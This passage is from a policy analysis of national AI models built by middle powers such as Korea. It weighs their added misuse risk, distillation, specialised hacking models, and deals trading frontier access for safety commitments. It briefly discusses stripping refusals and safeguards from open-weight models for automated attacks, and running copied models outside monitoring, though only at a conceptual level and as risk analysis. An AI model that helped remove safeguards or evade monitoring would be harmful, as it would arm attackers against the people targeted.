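where N is the number of attempts, P is the chance that each succeeds and h is the average harm from a success. AI's contribution is the difference between the harm with it and without it. For a new model, the sensible baseline is a world in which attackers already have the best open model.

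Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts a year, the best open model gives them a 2 percent success rate, and each success costs the victim $1 million. With these invented figures, the expected harm is $20 million a year. A new national model with a 1 percent success rate would add no harm, because no sensible attacker would switch to it. One with a 3 percent success rate would raise the expected harm to $30 million.

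The capability gap supports the objection. The from-scratch models that CNAS tracks are all far behind the frontier, and most are tiny compared with Kimi K3, which anyone can download. Size is a crude measure of ability, but K-EXAONE 2.0 also scored below three Chinese open models in science and software engineering in LG's own tests. A lightly adapted model usually adds even less to what is available, since its base model was already public.

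The objection is probably right about catastrophic risks from nearly all of today's domestic models, but it is weaker for ordinary crime. A model that writes fluent Thai could raise N by making it easier to defraud Thai speakers, even if it is worse than Kimi K3 at everything else.

Even weak models may erode safety norms, because a ministry that gets used to publishing them without testing for severe risks may keep doing so when its models are strong.

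### When a domestic model could start to matter

Chavez writes in *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* that Japan, India, Germany and Korea are all pursuing from-scratch models aimed at the frontier, which could close their gap with American developers. But Brookings expects five American companies to spend more than $700 billion in 2026, much of it on AI infrastructure. The Korean state is contributing about $3.5 billion in total to its frontier project, or half a percent of that amount. Even Chinese developers have trailed the American frontier by four to 14 months since 2023, according to Epoch AI.

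Leicht expects the gap between open and closed models to grow. He told 80,000 Hours that American laboratories have more computing power, can use their best models to build the next ones, and increasingly hide what they are doing from the developers behind them.

The objection seems more likely to fail because strong open models become scarce. Meta and Alibaba have kept recent models closed. If others did the same while national developers kept publishing theirs, a national model could eventually become the most capable one that anyone can download, even if it remained far behind the frontier.

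Distillation is a cheaper way to catch up, because a follower that trains on a stronger model's answers skips much of the research. It adds danger only if the stronger model is closed, since attackers can already download an open one. IDC (2026) points out that a copy of a closed model can run outside the original provider's safeguards, monitoring and access controls. However, Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, expects followers to lose this option if laboratories reserve their best models for the American government and a few privileged buyers.

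Specialised models are the most serious problem for the objection. A general index averages many abilities, so a model could be mediocre overall and still be the best available for a particular kind of attack. Governments also have a growing reason to build such models. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) argues that access to frontier AI is becoming part of national cyber defence, and that the June cutoff showed a foreign government can take it away. Chatham House thinks high defence spending could help smaller AI developers grow, and expects the field to become more securitised and probably more fragmented.

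Many specialised projects are harmless. CNAS's recent examples include a Korean shipbuilding model and a Taiwanese financial model. A military model on a closed network adds little to what the public can misuse, though outsiders can't check it. Korea's cybersecurity model is different because the ministry wants it to be very good at finding security flaws and also open source.

Anterola and colleagues account for this with a multiplier, s, which is 1 for a model that the public can use through a developer's servers. It can be higher for open weights, because users can remove the safeguards and build the model into automated attack tools. They stress that their values are illustrative, and there is no good evidence yet for the size of s.

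Leicht, who is sceptical of many safety arguments, has a similar worry about open "fast followers". If one stayed four months behind the frontier, American defenders would have four months to prepare for each dangerous new ability before "every terrorist" had it. Chinese developers already set a similar deadline, so a middle-power developer would shorten it only by releasing a model with a given ability before they do.

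### Trading access for safety commitments

On 17 June 2026, five days after the cutoff, Stanford and the Carnegie Endowment held a workshop on AI sovereignty with experts from civil society, industry and academia. According to Stanford FSI's memo on the workshop, debates about sovereignty rarely concern catastrophic risk because governments worry more about dependence, foreign companies extracting value from their economies and subordination to a great power. They tend to see AI-assisted biological attacks or rogue AI agents as remote.

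The timing may have exaggerated this, since almost everyone was then talking about the American "kill switch". A workshop of experts is also weaker evidence than a survey of governments. But the finding fits Korea's national competition, in which safety counted for only a small part of the score. The memo suggests that priorities could change if powerful models spread and caused serious harm across borders.

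It also proposes a bargain with countries that may be content with "good enough" AI for most purposes but still want the best models for a few. The United States could promise them dependable access to frontier models in return for safety and security commitments.

The memo leaves the mechanism to further research, but others have suggested parts of it. Frazier proposes a tiered system in which countries in the lowest tier would share basic research infrastructure and non-sensitive data with few restrictions. Those in higher tiers would get more advanced technology in exchange for more transparency, with technical monitoring and inspections to check compliance. Countries that followed the rules could get preferential access to scarce chips.

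Leicht described a narrower version to 80,000 Hours. Foreign companies that wanted access to restricted models like Mythos would have to meet security standards, probably set by the US government, covering their computer systems and any ties to China. These standards would help prevent theft of the models, but they would not require anyone to test whether a domestic model could help someone make biological weapons. A country could therefore get access without making its own models safer.

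The workshop identified three main obstacles to the bargain:

- **Trust.** Many governments do not believe that American promises will last. Fortune (2026) says the damage from the June order "cannot be undone". Technical relationships may be sturdier than political ones, because German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* finds that trust between European and American cybersecurity communities survived the order.
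- **Leverage.** The deal works best for a country that has something the United States wants, such as India's data or Brazil's energy. A country without such an asset has little to offer. Even one that has it may be able to threaten to withhold it only once, because companies would then look for other suppliers.
- **Different risks.** Commitments about catastrophic risk mean little to a government that is more worried about AI displacing workers in its informal economy.

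Leicht adds in *The Awareness Gap* that middle powers underestimate how much they will need frontier AI, so they may refuse the lasting concessions that a stable deal requires. The cutoff probably made them value access more and trust American promises less.

A domestic model could make the bargain easier or harder. Let a be the value of frontier access to a country, and f the value of what it would have without a deal, including its own model. Let q be the probability that the United States keeps its promise, d the disruption if it does not, and c the cost of the safety conditions. A country that signs can expect qa + (1 − q)(f − d) − c, and one that refuses gets f. It should therefore sign if

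q(a − f) − (1 − q)d > c

With invented values of a = 100, f = 40, q = 0.8 and d = 50, the left side is 48 − 10 = 38, so the country would accept conditions that impose a burden of up to 38. If it builds a modest model that raises f only to 45 but cuts the disruption, d, to 10 because hospitals and tax offices can keep working, the left side rises to 44 − 2 = 42. If its model is nearly as good as the frontier, with f = 80 and d still at 10, the left side falls to 16 − 2 = 14.

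A modest fallback model can make a country more willing to accept safety conditions, but a strong domestic model can make it much less willing. An open model already on the country's own machines would have about the same effect as the modest fallback.

### What safety advocates want from middle powers

Leicht's *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* (January 2026) criticises safety advocates for treating middle powers mainly as a way to influence American and Chinese laboratories, through campaigns for European regulation, international "red lines" and a treaty. Leicht thinks these campaigns are failing because the United States will not let other countries decide how it develops AI, and can retaliate against any that try.

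Leicht also thinks these campaigns hurt the advocates' cause. Advocates are asking a government to use its limited leverage for a global benefit when its voters want it to look after the country. In Washington, the campaigns let opponents dismiss safety rules as "European-style". He complains that many advocates hesitate to support European data centres and frontier models "for the bad reason that it might create another party to the AI race".

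He would rather they helped middle powers with problems those countries already recognise, or soon will. These include defending against AI-assisted crime and terrorism, sustaining their economies if revenue moves to American laboratories, and avoiding conflicts over who has the technology. He thinks this work would reduce serious risks even if it made governments less interested in regulating frontier models.

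Schwab and colleagues reply that it is not yet possible to tell from the published record whether Leicht is right about regulation. They cite two opposing arguments about Europe's influence. One is that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and give only European customers the extra documentation, so European rules need not change the model. The other is that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model, and a separate version for each market would cost too much, so companies that sign the code will follow it worldwide. Leicht calls the code's safety chapter "a very effective implementation tool", but doubts that the EU could enforce it against an American company that found it burdensome.

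Leicht's criticism applies much less to domestic developers. Korea does not need leverage over Washington to make Naver test a model that runs on state-funded chips, and protecting Korean companies from a badly tested hacking tool is in the national interest. Safety advocates who worked on such testing would be doing roughly what he recommends.

The fear of "another party to the AI race" is also more reasonable than he allows. His own argument about fast followers implies that an additional developer can be dangerous if it publishes the weights of strong models. There is much less reason to worry about a European laboratory that keeps its weights private, and less still about a data centre that runs existing models.

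### What would show who is right

Several events in the next year or two could separate these accounts:

| Event | Evidence that more developers weaken norms | Evidence that they do no harm or help |
|---|---|---|
| A leading laboratory relaxes a threshold | It cites a middle power's model as a reason | It cites only American or Chinese rivals |
| Korea's frontier project approaches 10²⁶ operations | The government raises the threshold or exempts the project | The government applies the safety duty in full |
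| A middle power negotiates assured access | It uses its own model as a reason to refuse safety conditions | It accepts them and tests its own models the same way |
| Naver finishes the cybersecurity model | The weights come out with no test for severe misuse | The ministry tests first and is willing to withhold them |

Korea's cybersecurity model offers the clearest test of the claim that domestic models add no danger. Korea's AI safety institute could remove the model's refusals and give it the same hacking tasks, tools and computing budget as the best open model available at the time. If the Korean model succeeded no more often, publishing it would probably add little risk. If it completed attacks that the other model could not, the claim would not hold for it, even if it scored low on a general index.
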